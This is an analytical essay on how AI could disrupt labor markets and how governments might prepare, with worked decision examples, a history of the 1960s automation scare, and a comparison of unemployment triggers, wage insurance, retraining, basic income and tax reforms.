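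Economists who doubt the collapse can argue that new tasks for people will offset some of the automation. Estimates by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which Korinek and colleagues use, suggest that new work for people roughly kept pace with automation in the United States from 1947 to 1987, and appeared at about half that rate from 1987 to 2017. At the more recent rate, the net loss of human tasks in the extreme scenario would be 13.5% of all work instead of 27%. However, earlier machines could do only a narrow range of things, so people were the obvious choice for new tasks. AI that can do every existing task might be able to do most new ones from the start.

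Another reply is that some human work will stay scarce. Patients may insist on a human nurse, and the law may require a human judge. In the example, pay stays at $1,000 for as long as a single task needs a person. Scarcity has a similar effect in the extreme scenario, where wages outside the cognitive occupations are 34% higher than without AI. But this depends on robots lagging behind, which is built into the model as an assumption until 2030. The economists in the survey, who were asked to imagine capable robots, expect blue-collar jobs to shrink from 13% of the labor force to 8% by 2050 under rapid progress, while care and service jobs grow from 46% to 57%. If millions of office workers retrained as nurses, nursing would also become less scarce, and nurses' pay would rise less.

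### Amodei's and Acemoglu's predictions

In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could push American unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. In the extreme scenario, unemployment reaches 11.9% at the start of 2030, so even the low end of his range requires something like that scenario, in which AI does 30% of all work, mostly without people. If pay is very rigid, unemployment reaches 15.2%. Reaching 20% would require AI more capable than in the extreme scenario, or falling spending and financial trouble that add to the layoffs. The surveyed economists expect only 6% in 2030 even if progress is rapid.

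Fortune (2026) reports that unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026 and that McCrory saw no significant effect of AI on the American labor market. This is consistent with Amodei's prediction, because unemployment hardly moves before 2028 even in the extreme scenario. But unemployment would have to rise by about six percentage points in four years for him to be right.

Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which would raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years. He reasoned that most of the tasks AI could then affect were of low value, hard to automate reliably, or both. The modest scenario reaches the same total by 2030, with unemployment just 0.1 percentage points higher than without AI, so his figure implies job losses too small to notice in national data. But his estimate depends on what AI could do in 2024, and AI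 can now do much more. Acemoglu also expects labor's share of income to fall, so workers could be worse off than the small job losses suggest.

Amodei and Acemoglu describe AI doing different amounts of work. If Acemoglu assumed that AI would do 30% of all work by 2030, his method would give a much larger productivity gain, since Korinek and colleagues calculate productivity in much the same way.

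### How the date and the pace change the damage

The AI Futures Project thinks AI able to automate all white-collar work could well exist before 2028. In the model, this would mean AI could affect 62% of all tasks, more than the extreme scenario assumes for 2030. But if firms used it for only a fifth of those tasks, AI would be involved in 12% of all work, the same as in the substantial scenario. So even if the earliest forecasts of human-level AI are right, the labor market could still be fairly ordinary in 2030 if adoption is slow.

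A slower change also does less harm, even if the same number of jobs are lost. In the model, about 7% of cognitive workers leave their jobs each year in normal times. In the extreme scenario, cognitive employment falls by roughly 10% a year in 2028 and 2029, so employers can't avoid layoffs even if they stop hiring. Spread over 20 years, the same fall would be 1.2% a year, and employers could manage it by leaving one in six vacancies unfilled. Most people who already had jobs would keep them, and the harm would fall on young people looking for their first job.

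More time helps less with the division of income between labor and capital. The economists expect labor's share to fall by about ten percentage points by 2050 under rapid progress, which is two thirds of the decline that the extreme scenario produces within a few years. In Korinek and Suh's model, full automation lowers wages whether it takes five years or twenty. A country on the slower path has time to help workers change occupations, but if machines eventually do nearly everything, it will still need another source of income for most people.

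## Whether to start now or wait: a worked decision

A government that takes the threat of large disruption seriously still has to choose between preparing this year and waiting a few years, when it will know more. Economists have several methods for comparing the two options, and the methods don't always give the same answer. An invented example shows how they differ.

### One program and four forecasts

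Suppose a program takes four years to build and, once running, would prevent a loss of 100 if AI disrupts the economy. The government can start building it now or in four years. Starting now costs 8 more because the government spends the money sooner and pays for four extra years of upkeep.

The choice matters only if disruption comes between four and eight years from now, when preparations started now would be ready and those started later would not. The expected gain from starting now is therefore 100 times the chance of disruption in those four years, and starting now is worthwhile if that chance is above 8%.

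For now, we treat forecasts of AI's arrival as forecasts of disruption. The table uses Ord's curve, the narrow curve with the same 12-year median, and the median expert's forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. It also includes an invented near-term curve, with a median of two years and a log standard deviation of 0.8, for someone who expects AI very soon but allows for delays.

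| Forecast | Before year 4 | Years 4 to 8 | After year 8, or never | Expected gain, against a cost of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 15% | 20% | 65% | 20 |
| Narrow curve | 2% | 20% | 78% | 20 |
| Near-term curve | 81% | 15% | 4% | 15 |
| Median panel expert | 2% | 7% | 91% | 7 |

Ord's forecast spans a century and the narrow one a few decades, yet both lead to the same decision. So a wide spread of dates is not in itself a reason to start. The case for starting would be strongest for someone certain that disruption will arrive in year six, who would spend 8 to gain 100. A wider forecast can even weaken the case by moving probability out of the years that matter. The panel expert should wait, but by a small margin.

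The near-term forecaster gives the program an 81% chance of being too late, but the expected gain of 15 still exceeds 8. In his interview with Wiblin, Ord warns against rejecting a long project for fear of feeling like a "chump" if AI makes it obsolete. A project can become obsolete even when starting it was the right decision.

But the figure of 8 assumes that the government will pay for the program sooner or later. If the program is useless once disruption has happened, a government that waited could cancel it and save the whole price. Say the price is 30 now, or 22 if work starts in four years. For the near-term forecaster, the expected extra cost of starting now becomes

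0.81 × 30 + 0.19 × 8 ≈ 26,

which is more than the gain of 15. On Ord's curve the same correction raises the cost only to about 11, well below 20. Someone who expects disruption within two years should therefore look for something faster to build. Ord's town beside the volcano faces a similar choice. If the eruption is less than a year away, there is no time to build earthworks to divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan. It should build the earthworks as well, in case the eruption takes longer.

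### When disruption comes later than the AI

Adding a diffusion lag changes these results. With a three-year lag, disruption in years four to eight requires AI to arrive in years one to five. The next table gives the chance of disruption in years four to eight for several fixed lags.

| Forecast of AI | No delay | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 20% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
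| Narrow curve | 20% | 5% | under 1% | 0% |
| Near-term curve | 15% | 68% | 69% | 0% |
| Median panel expert | 7% | 3% | 1% | 0% |

If disruption follows the AI's arrival after a short delay, the near-term forecaster becomes the strongest supporter of starting now. The AI arrives before the program is ready, but most of the disruption comes after that point. Under the narrow curve, the same delay weakens the case for starting now, and a government that trusted that curve could safely wait.

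With a ten-year delay between capable AI and economic disruption, nobody needs to start preparing yet, because disruption within eight years would require AI that already exists. That column is little reassurance to a finance ministry, though, because the delay may already have begun for call centers or junior programmers.

### What waiting could teach

The example so far leaves out anything the government could learn by waiting, so it understates the case for delay. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value." *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced the idea to environmental economics, using the decision whether to develop a piece of land. Development is permanent, but an owner who waits can still develop the land later.

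Suppose the land is worth 10 as wilderness. Development would be worth either 0 or 16, with equal chances, and the owner will find out which next year. An owner who has to decide today compares 10 with an average of 8 and keeps the wilderness. One who waits will develop if the answer is 16 and otherwise keep the wilderness, for an average of 13. The option value is the difference of 3. In general it is

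option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B]),

where A and B are the values of the two choices and E means the average over what might turn out to be true. It can't be negative, because an owner who learns something useless can ignore it.

The same reasoning applies to business investment. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, describes a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At 10% interest, building now yields an expected profit of $300, so under the usual rule the firm should build. But a firm that waits a year, and builds only if the price rises, can expect a profit worth $386 today, so the freedom to wait is worth $86.

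Waiting also costs the firm a year's sales. If the factory cost less than $642, that loss would be larger than the gain from waiting, and the firm should build at once. Pindyck later developed this approach in a book with Avinash Dixit. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that their option value is mathematically the same as the one in environmental economics.

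In the program example, starting now is ahead by 20 − 8 = 12 on Ord's curve, so waiting is better if what the government would learn is worth more than 12. The threshold is also 12 on the narrow curve, but 7 on the near-term curve.

One thing it might learn is which program it needs. Displaced workers may be able to move into other jobs and need retraining, or there may be too few jobs and they will need income. Suppose the government will know which in four years, and that the two programs have nothing in common. If it starts one now and has guessed wrong, it will have no protection in years four to eight, which costs it 20 on Ord's curve, and it will have to buy the other program for 22. So

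value of learning = chance of guessing wrong × 42.

If the government thinks either program is equally likely to be the better one, learning is worth 21 and it should wait. If it is 80% sure which program is better, learning is worth only 8.4 and it should start now. The break-even point is about 71%. Governments are usually uncertain about both the date and the remedy, and while uncertainty about the date can favor starting early, uncertainty about the remedy favors waiting.

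All this depends on learning something within the four years. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls the assumption in the land example "independent learning," because the information arrives whatever the owner does. Some facts about AI will arrive that way, such as whether firms that reorganize around it need far fewer people. But a government can't tell from AI test scores whether its agencies are able to pay a new benefit on time, and it would learn more about that from a small trial than from waiting. Waiting might not reveal the date either, if Ord is right that it will stay uncertain until the last moment.

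Option value doesn't always favor waiting, either. Land left alone this year will still be there next year, but a government that waits may lose the chance to prepare. The OECD notes that spending on a policy and losing the benefits it would protect can both be irreversible. For example, a government can't recover money it spent on the wrong agency, and workers can't recover the savings and careers they lost before the right agency existed.

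Sometimes the choice is now or never, as when a law that could pass this year may have no chance under the next government. Pindyck's firm would build today if it could never build later. In the Forethought essay, Ord reasons this way about writing a book. He thinks a book needs about five years to have an effect, so on his forecast it keeps 80% of its expected value. On his curve, a program begun today has about a 65% chance of being ready before a disruption that comes within 50 years. If losses decades away count in full, the program's expected gain is 65, more than its cost of 30. The near-term forecaster should still refuse, because the expected gain on that forecast is only 19.

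### When nobody agrees on the probabilities

Members of a cabinet may disagree about which of these forecasts to believe. If the cabinet averages them with equal weights and assumes no delay, the chance of disruption in years four to eight is about 16%, twice the 8% threshold. The exact weights matter little, because only the panel expert's forecast is below the threshold, and only by one percentage point. But some members may object to putting any probability on such an event.

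The statistician L. J. Savage proposed a rule that needs no probabilities, called minimax regret. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, define the regret of a choice in a particular future as

regret = result of the best choice for that future − result of the choice made.

The rule is to pick the choice whose largest regret is smallest. If the government starts now, its regret is at most 8, the amount it could have saved by waiting. If it waits and disruption comes in years four to eight, its regret is 92, because it loses 100 and saves only 8. By this rule, the government should start now.

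The rule favors starting whenever the loss is above 16, twice the extra cost, however improbable that loss is. It would give the same answer if the chance of disruption in those years were one in a thousand and the expected gain only 0.1. Lempert and colleagues count this disregard for probability among the rule's defects, along with its disregard for how many people hold a view. Anyone can change the result by imagining a worse future. If opponents imagine one in which the program itself does 200 of harm, the rule favors waiting.

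Lempert and colleagues developed robust decision making for what they call deep uncertainty, when the people involved can't agree on how the world works, how likely things are, or how good or bad the outcomes would be. They look for a strategy that does reasonably well under many forecasts rather than the best one under a single forecast. A computer generates hundreds to millions of scenarios, each combining a strategy with a guess about the world. Analysts look for a strategy with small regret in most of them, meaning it does almost as well as the best strategy for that scenario. They then have the computer search for futures in which it fails, and the decision-makers can argue about whether those futures are worth guarding against.

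Single forecasts fare badly, which is the reason for using so many scenarios. In 1893 an American press association asked 74 commentators to describe life in the 1990s. One predicted that businesses would communicate by electric transmissions, and another that rising productivity would make three hours a long working day. Nobody at the time could have said which predictions to trust, but the collection contained useful warnings.

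This method still uses probabilities. Lempert and colleagues suggest asking how different the probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion, and testing a strategy against a range of plausible distributions. The table of delays is a small test of this kind, with 16 combinations of forecast and delay. Starting now is better in seven of them and waiting is better in nine. But when starting is the wrong choice, it is worse than waiting by at most 8, while waiting can be worse than starting by as much as 69 − 8 = 61. A government that wanted to avoid a serious mistake would start, unless it was confident of a long delay. These counts don't reflect how likely each combination is, and a test that included wrong or harmful programs would be less favorable to starting.

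Robust strategies also tend to be adaptive, with planned points for changing course. Lempert and colleagues applied their method to global economic growth and the environment, and rejected every fixed policy they tested. Their most promising strategy set ten-year environmental targets and adjusted policy each year to meet them, but relaxed the effort if costs rose too high.

The program could also be adaptive. Suppose the first two years of work are the same whichever kind of help people turn out to need, and doing that work early costs only 2 more. The government does it now, waits until year four to choose a program, and finishes in year six. Compared with waiting, this protects the country in years six to eight, which have a 9% chance of disruption on Ord's curve. The gain is 9 − 2 = 7, and the government still learns which program to build.

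| Strategy | Advantage over simply waiting, on Ord's curve |
|---|---|
| Start everything now | 12, minus the value of learning |
| Do the shared part now and choose in year 4 | 7 |

Doing the shared part first is therefore better than waiting, however much there is to learn, and better than starting everything if learning is worth more than 5. Korinek similarly suggests introducing a small basic income that the government can enlarge if necessary. The advantage disappears if the early work is useless for most of the programs the government might choose.

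### When the argument from uncertainty succeeds

The example leads to a general condition. A government should start now if

chance of disruption in the years that matter × loss prevented > extra cost of starting early + value of what waiting would teach.

Starting now helps only if disruption comes after a program started today would be ready but before one started after the wait would be. The disruption must also come without enough warning, because a government that sees it coming can stop waiting. If half of the disruptions in years four to eight would give four years' notice, the expected gain on Ord's curve falls from 20 to 10, and even a small value of learning would make waiting the better choice.

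So the argument fails for a program that a government could build in a few months, because the government can wait for a signal. It also fails if the lag is long, if the program would prevent little of the loss, or if nobody knows what kind of program to build. It is strongest for slow work that many futures would require. Pointing out that the date is uncertain is a good reply to someone who is sure AI is decades away, or who wants to wait for certainty, but it does not establish any of the other quantities in the condition.

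A government can also wait one year instead of four. If each year of delay saves 2, starting now is better when the chance of disruption in the fifth year alone is above 2%. Ord's curve gives about 5%, the narrow curve 3% and the panel expert 1%. Reviewing the decision each year guards against a common failure, in which a government decides to wait and never reconsiders. It also gives the panel expert a reason to change course if forecasts keep moving earlier.

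### The automation scare of the 1960s

The United States has faced this decision before. By the early 1960s, computers were running assembly lines and taking over office work. In *Confronting Automation*, McGee describes a growing "automation panic" in the press and among the public. Unemployment had risen gradually after the Korean War and was higher at the peak of each boom than at the previous peak.

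According to Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014), President John F. Kennedy asked Congress for a program to train or retrain several hundred thousand workers over four years, especially in places where technology had caused chronic unemployment. Congress passed the Manpower Development and Training Act in 1962. In March 1964 a group of academics, writers and activists went much further, arguing in "The Triple Revolution," a memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson, that computers and self-regulating machines were breaking the link between jobs and income, and that the government should guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right.

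That August Congress created a commission to study the problem. The New York Review of Books observed that the economy was already booming, and that the commission's task was to "exorcise the specter of technological unemployment." Its 14 members included the economist Robert Solow, the union leader Walter Reuther and Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM. Watson dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because IBM sold them.

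*Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, rejected both panic and complacency. The commission found that output per hour had grown by about 3.2% a year since 1947, up from 2% in the previous 35 years. This was a real acceleration but not a sharp break, and the commission didn't expect one in the next decade. It blamed the high unemployment on weak demand. Output had grown by only 2.4% a year from 1953 to 1960, and the commission estimated that an extra 0.4 points a year would have kept unemployment from rising. It concluded that technology affected which workers lost their jobs, but that the number who did and the time they spent out of work depended on demand.

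Events supported this diagnosis. After tax cuts in 1964, unemployment fell from 5.0% in August of that year to 3.8% in February 1966, when the report came out. Spending on the Vietnam War was also rising, so the tax cuts may not explain the whole fall.

The scare was a false alarm about mass unemployment, but some places did lose many jobs. The commission's chairman, Howard Bowen, pointed out that coal mining had lost 46% of its jobs between 1947 and 1954, and called Appalachia "evidence of our failure to cope with it." The retraining program was meant for places like Appalachia, which needed help whether or not computers were about to replace workers elsewhere.

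The preparations were also small. Several hundred thousand trainees made up less than 1% of a labor force of about 70 million, and the commission took 14 people and their staff a year. Even if the training did little for the people who took it, it was an inexpensive precaution. A guaranteed income for everyone, by contrast, would have committed the country to a huge and lasting expense, on the theory that there would soon be too little work, less than two years before unemployment fell below 4%. In the terms of the worked example, the government gained a great deal by waiting to learn which program it needed.

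The commission recommended ambitious measures, including an income floor for families and public jobs for people who couldn't find other work. It justified them by poverty and existing unemployment rather than by a coming wave of automation. Reuther and four other members complained that the report lacked urgency and said the remaining obstacles were political. Two members from industry thought the report gave technology too little credit. The country never adopted a general income floor, so we can't learn from the scare whether the larger precautions would have been worthwhile.

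The commission's calm was reasonable because it expected years of notice. One of its studies found that, for 20 major innovations, the average time from discovery to commercial product had fallen from 37 years in the early twentieth century to 14 after the Second World War. Another found that it took a further 1 to 15 years for half the firms in an industry to adopt an innovation. The commission concluded that most discoveries likely to affect the economy within a decade were already in development, where people could see them coming. A government can't count on that much notice with AI. Scott Alexander gives a one in four chance of a lag under three years, but the program in the example takes four years to build.

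## Which preparations hold up across the range of dates

Few economic policies work well across all plausible dates for human-level AI. A bookkeeping course is little use to someone who finishes it after AI has taken over bookkeeping, and an investment fund that needs 30 years to grow can't help anyone laid off in 2028. Dynan and colleagues think policies that are robust to different scenarios would be especially valuable because AI's effects are uncertain. A policy's robustness depends mostly on its lead time, its cost if disruption never comes, and how easily a later government can undo it.

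| Measure | Lead time | Cost if disruption never comes | How easy to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better labor data, stress tests | Months to 2 years | Very small | Easy |
| Unemployment benefits with a trigger | 1 to 3 years, then weeks | Small until the trigger fires | Easy |
| Wage insurance | 1 to 2 years | Small | Easy |
| Retraining | 1 to 3 years, plus the course | Moderate | Easy, but trainees lose their time |
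| Small basic income | 2 to 4 years | Large unless payments are tiny | Hard |
| Moving taxes from labor to capital | 2 to 5 years | Possibly less investment | Slow |
| Broad ownership of capital | Decades | Small if the assets hold their value | Easy to spend, hard to rebuild |

The entries are rough judgments for a country like the United States, counted from the decision to start.

In *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate eleven policies for managing disruption from AI. One of their tests is durability across scenarios, alongside agency and democratic empowerment, welfare and resilience, and feasibility. Durability needs its own test because a policy can greatly improve people's welfare in one future and do nothing for them in another.

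The Google DeepMind paper *Economic Policy for AGI* uses an automated, multi-agent method to compare 24 policies in futures that range from mild disruption to an economy that no longer needs human labor. It recommends a phased "least regret" strategy centered on a negative income tax, which pays people more as their earnings fall, and supported by targeted industrial policy. Because the recommendation rests on this method, it is weaker evidence than results from actual government programs.

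In *The AI Labor Debate*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, Tawil (2026) looks for measures that people could support whatever they expect from AI. He divides people into three camps. The alarmed, such as Amodei, expect AI to replace much white-collar labor within about a decade. The patient, such as Narayanan, expect a change over several decades. The excited, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, expect AI to create more work than it destroys. Tawil thinks all three camps could agree to collect better data and to pilot wage insurance and training for the occupations most at risk. He keeps these steps modest on purpose, as a base that governments can expand if disruption comes.

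### Better data and rehearsals

The US Census Bureau asks firms a yes-or-no question about whether they use AI, so a bank where three people use a chatbot gives the same answer as one that has automated its whole claims office. Tawil wants the Department of Labor to explore partnerships with AI developers, payroll companies and hiring platforms, which could show how heavily firms use AI and what happens to hiring and pay at the same time. He would also track how reliably AI does real work, how much the earliest adopters spend on it, and whether it helps workers or replaces them.

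To run the kind of stress test Korinek proposed, a state could take the extreme scenario from his 2026 model, in which unemployment roughly triples, and work out how long its unemployment fund would last and whether its computers could process the claims. The British government has done some of this: its departments have stress-tested policy since 2023 using a set of scenarios that the Government Office for Science updates in *AI Scenarios 2030*.

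Rehearsals can also expose problems that wouldn't show up in a spreadsheet, such as two agencies that each expect the other to act. *Infinite Potential*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), draws on 26 games in which participants responded to severe economic disruption caused by AI. They identified the capabilities and playbooks they thought a government would need beforehand. The games can't show how likely such a crisis is, but they are inexpensive, and officials can repeat them as AI changes.

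Collecting data and rehearsing responses are useful whenever disruption arrives, though neither provides income to people who need it. Both are most useful if governments have time to apply what they learn before the disruption.

### An automatic trigger, step by step

Unemployment insurance replaces part of a worker's lost pay for a limited time. A legislature can decide in advance that payments will rise, or last longer, once an economic indicator crosses a threshold. The United States has had such a program since 1970. It adds 13 weeks of benefits in a state where the insured unemployment rate averages at least 5% over 13 weeks and is at least 20% higher than in the same period of the previous two years. The insured rate counts only people drawing regular benefits, so it leaves out the people AI may affect first: graduates looking for a first job, most freelancers, and anyone whose benefits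 have run out.

The ordinary unemployment rate is a better indicator. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending out payments automatically when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises at least half a percentage point above its lowest level of the past 12 months. We can try her rule on Korinek's extreme scenario by supposing that unemployment is 4.2% through December 2027 and then rises by the same amount every month, to 11.9% at the start of 2030.

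| Month | Unemployment | Three-month average | Rise above the low |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0.0 |
| January 2028 | 4.5% | 4.3% | 0.1 |
| February 2028 | 4.8% | 4.5% | 0.3 |
| March 2028 | 5.2% | 4.8% | 0.6 |

The trigger fires on the March figure, which the government publishes in early April. If agencies need another month to change their payments, the larger checks arrive in May, when unemployment is already 5.8%. That delay is tolerable, but fixed thresholds can be much slower. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* ties measures to scenarios with 5% and 10% unemployment. On this path, the three-month average passes 5% in April 2028 but doesn't pass 10% until August 2029.

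In the substantial scenario, Sahm's rule might never be triggered. Unemployment ends up only about 0.8 points higher than it would have been without AI. Spread over two years, that is 0.4 points a year, just below the rule's threshold, even though almost 4% of cognitive jobs have disappeared. A trigger based on unemployment in cognitive occupations would work better, because that rate rises by about 1.6 points, enough to set off the rule after nine months. But the official survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so this version would miss graduates who have never had a job.

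If pay falls before employment does, as Imas expects, a trigger based on unemployment would also activate too late. Governments could add a measure of earnings in exposed occupations, but wage figures are noisy, and average pay can rise because the lowest-paid workers have lost their jobs.

Sahm's rule also gives false alarms. It fired on the figures for July 2024, and no recession followed, partly because unemployment had risen as more people entered the labor force. Suppose an AI disruption has a 5% chance of starting in any year and always sets off the trigger, and that something else sets it off in 15% of other years. When it fires, the chance that AI is the cause is

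0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.15) = 26%.

About three alarms in four would then have a cause other than AI. For unemployment benefits this hardly matters, because someone laid off in an ordinary recession needs the money too. Automation and a recession may also cause layoffs at the same time. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) cites research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation occur in the first year of a recession. A false alarm is also inexpensive, since an extra $300 a week for two million people over 13 weeks costs about $8 billion. The same trigger would be a poor way to start a permanent basic income or a new tax, because the government would probably be reacting to an ordinary recession.

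The rule for ending the payments needs as much thought as the rule for starting them. The 1970 program compares unemployment with its level in the previous two years, so it can shut off while unemployment is still high, because unemployment has stopped rising. If AI permanently removes jobs, that shutoff would end the payments when people most need them. A law could instead keep benefits high until unemployment falls below a set level. The law also has to specify what happens when data are missing. The United States has no official unemployment rate for October 2025, because a government shutdown prevented the survey.

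Even a well-designed trigger depends on agencies that can carry it out. In 2020 Congress added a flat $600 a week to unemployment benefits, largely because many state computer systems were too old to calculate a share of each person's previous pay, and so many people received more than they had earned at work. Replacing those systems takes years and would help in any recession, so it is one of the safest preparations a government can start now.

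Automatic benefits work best if disruption arrives in the early 2030s and people need money while they look for work. They could also help with disruption in 2028 if agencies can run them by then. They help less if the jobs never return, because unemployment insurance is designed for a labor market where most people eventually find another job.

### Wage insurance and shorter hours

Wage insurance pays people who lose a job and take a lower-paying one. Someone who earned $52,000 and now earns $44,000 might receive half of the $8,000 difference each year for two years. Unlike unemployment benefits, the payments begin when the person starts work, so they reward taking a job quickly.

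The United States tried this for workers aged 50 and over who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. AI Frontiers reports that the program raised their probability of employment by an estimated 8% to 17% and largely paid for itself, because the workers paid more tax and drew fewer benefits. Tawil adds that it raised their long-term earnings. This is unusually good evidence for a labor program, though it comes from an economy where other employers were still hiring.

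Wage insurance would remain affordable even in a large disruption. If 15 million people each received $5,000 a year, it would cost $75 billion, about a quarter of 1% of American GDP. It is suited to a situation where AI eliminates some occupations while others still need people. It doesn't help people who can't find any job, or whose pay falls while they stay with the same employer.

Firms can also limit layoffs by spreading the lost hours across their staff. Under Germany's *Kurzarbeit*, or short-time work, a firm that needs 20% less labor can cut everyone's hours by 20%, and the government replaces part of the lost pay. AI Frontiers credits the program with making Germany the only G7 country to avoid rising unemployment in the 2008 financial crisis. But the work came back after that crisis. If AI permanently replaces the work, the subsidy only keeps people waiting in jobs that won't recover.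 Because nobody can be sure at the start whether the work will return, a time limit on the subsidy would reduce this harm.

### Retraining

Economists support retraining more than its record seems to justify. Karger and colleagues asked survey respondents to forecast the effects of six policies if the government introduced each alone. Among the economists, 71.8% supported retraining for unemployed people who leave jobs at high risk of automation, and 19.9% opposed it. The economists predicted that under rapid AI progress, retraining would raise labor force participation in 2030 by one percentage point, or about 2.76 million people, and add 0.2 percentage points to annual growth.

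That would recover about three tenths of the fall in participation that the same economists expect by 2030 if AI progresses rapidly. Participation includes people who are looking for work, so not all of the 2.76 million would have jobs. The economists gave the policy only a 10% chance of becoming law.

Tawil reviews less encouraging evidence. The benefits of one important American retraining program faded over time, partly because the skills it taught became obsolete. Courses in sales, services and social science probably don't raise wages, while technical and health courses do better. But technical jobs also seem to be among the most exposed to AI, so technical courses may prepare people for some of the least secure work.

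The length of a course therefore matters a lot. If the software tasks that AI can finish keep getting ten times longer each year, a student who starts a two-year programming course will graduate when AI can handle tasks a hundred times as long as it could at the start. A three-month course carries much less of this risk. Tawil recommends fast credentials and incentives for on-the-job training, which at least let an employer choose skills that are needed now.

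Retraining works best when change is slow or affects a few occupations at a time. It can still help in a fast disruption if AI takes over office work well before robots can do physical work, as in Korinek's extreme scenario, where an accountant could gain a lot by becoming an electrician. If machines eventually do nearly everything, retraining fails however well the government designs it. Supporters can fairly reply that a pilot costs little and doesn't commit anyone to a national program. They have a weaker answer to the worry that officials will choose training because it sounds constructive, then treat it as a substitute for income.

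### A basic income that starts small

A universal basic income pays everyone a regular sum with no conditions. A government would not have to define what counts as a job destroyed by AI or judge who deserves help. The main drawback is cost. Paying 270 million American adults $100 a month would cost $324 billion a year, around 1% of GDP, and paying them $1,000 a month would cost around 10%.

Starting with small payments, as Korinek proposed in 2023, would mainly help a government build a system for paying everyone. A government that pays everyone $100 once a year would spend $27 billion and learn which bank details are wrong, who is missing from its lists and how much fraud to expect. In an emergency, it could raise the amount within weeks. Opponents reasonably worry that politicians would raise it before every election. A rule that ties increases to a large and lasting fall in employment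 would make that harder, but a later legislature could change the rule.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that a payment fixed in dollars would quickly become irrelevant in a fast-growing economy. At the extreme scenario's growth rate of 15% a year, its share of GDP would halve in about five years. Linking the payment to total output or to the capital stock would solve this, but would also return some of the tax the government collects. Suppose capital earns 5% a year and the government takes 30% of that, or 1.5% of the capital. If it pays households a basic income worth 0.5% of the capital, the net tax is 1% of the capital, and the effective rate falls from 30% to 20%. The government has to make up the difference elsewhere or accept less net revenue.

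Many critics also expect basic income to make people work less. It is the only one of the survey's six policies that the economists thought would substantially reduce participation, by two percentage points. In a three-year American experiment that paid 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month, Eva Vivalt and colleagues also found a two-point fall in participation compared with a control group, and people worked about 1.3 hours less a week. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found no fall in overall employment in Alaska, which has paid every resident a much smaller yearly dividend since 1982, though part-time work increased. A two-point fall is a real drawback when there are plenty of jobs, but it matters much less that some people stop competing for jobs if AI has made them scarce.

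The negative income tax in the Google DeepMind paper is meant to provide similar protection at a lower cost. Suppose it guarantees $12,000 a year and takes back 50 cents for each dollar earned. Someone with no earnings gets $12,000, someone who earns $8,000 gets another $8,000, and payments stop when earnings reach $24,000. Total spending rises automatically when many people lose pay, without a separate trigger. The policy would also help people whose wages fall while they keep their jobs, which unemployment insurance doesn't do. It therefore depends unusually little on when the disruption comes. But low earners keep only half of each extra dollar, and a system that relies on annual tax returns could pay people a year too late. Monthly payroll records could shorten that delay, if the tax agency had them.

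### Taxing labor less and capital more

Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) argues that if AI becomes a general substitute for human labor, the central challenge will be sharing the gains rather than stimulating growth. Many tax systems are poorly suited to sharing them because they tax wages more heavily than income from capital.

In an economy with an income of 100, of which workers receive 60, a government that taxes labor at 25% and capital at 15% (both rates are invented) raises 21. If labor's share falls to 45%, roughly as in the extreme scenario, and the economy doesn't grow, revenue drops to 19.5, a loss of 7%. With the extreme scenario's 32% growth, revenue rises to about 26, though that is a smaller share of the economy than before. The danger to public budgets is therefore that capital's share grows quickly while output doesn't.

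A single 21% rate on labor and capital income would raise the same amount today and would take the same share of GDP even if the split between the two changed. It would also reduce the tax advantage of replacing workers. However, a higher tax on capital can reduce investment or push companies to move their profits abroad, and a country would face these problems even if AI turned out to be unimportant. AI Frontiers describes a shift toward taxing consumption as one way to avoid having to distinguish between labor and capital. Such a tax falls more heavily on the poor unless the government compensates them.

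A tax on automation itself has a different purpose, which is to discourage layoffs that cost firms more in total than they save. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that replace workers without accounting for the customers other firms lose as a result. Suppose ten identical firms can each save 20 by replacing some of their staff, but the workers each firm lays off then spend less everywhere, which costs each of the ten firms 3. Each firm gains 17 from its own layoffs, so all ten go ahead, and each ends up losing 10 (20 − 30 = −10). A tax of 27, equal to the damage a firm does to the other nine, would prevent this. It would still allow automation that saved a firm more than 30, because the savings would exceed the total loss to the ten firms.

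In the model, only this tax fully corrects the problem. Retraining and giving workers shares in the firm partly help. A basic income and a tax on capital income don't help, because neither changes what a firm gains by replacing the next worker. The result depends on displaced workers spending much less, which is less likely if they soon find other jobs. In practice, officials would have to decide whether a new accounting system replaces people or helps them, the same difficulty that makes AI hard to steer.

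Some politicians and researchers prefer to tax the tokens, or pieces of text, that AI systems process. Tokens are easy to count, but the tax would be the same on a token that helps a nurse as on one that replaces a clerk. A tax on computing power has the same defect, and 45.9% of the economists in the survey opposed it. Equalizing tax rates on labor and capital looks more robust than either, since it doesn't require anyone to identify AI.

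### Owning part of the capital

If income moves from workers to owners, becoming owners could also protect people. Trammell and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, note that capital's share of income could rise greatly even if many well-paid jobs remain, which would increase inequality without mass unemployment. Wage insurance and retraining would do little to reduce that inequality.

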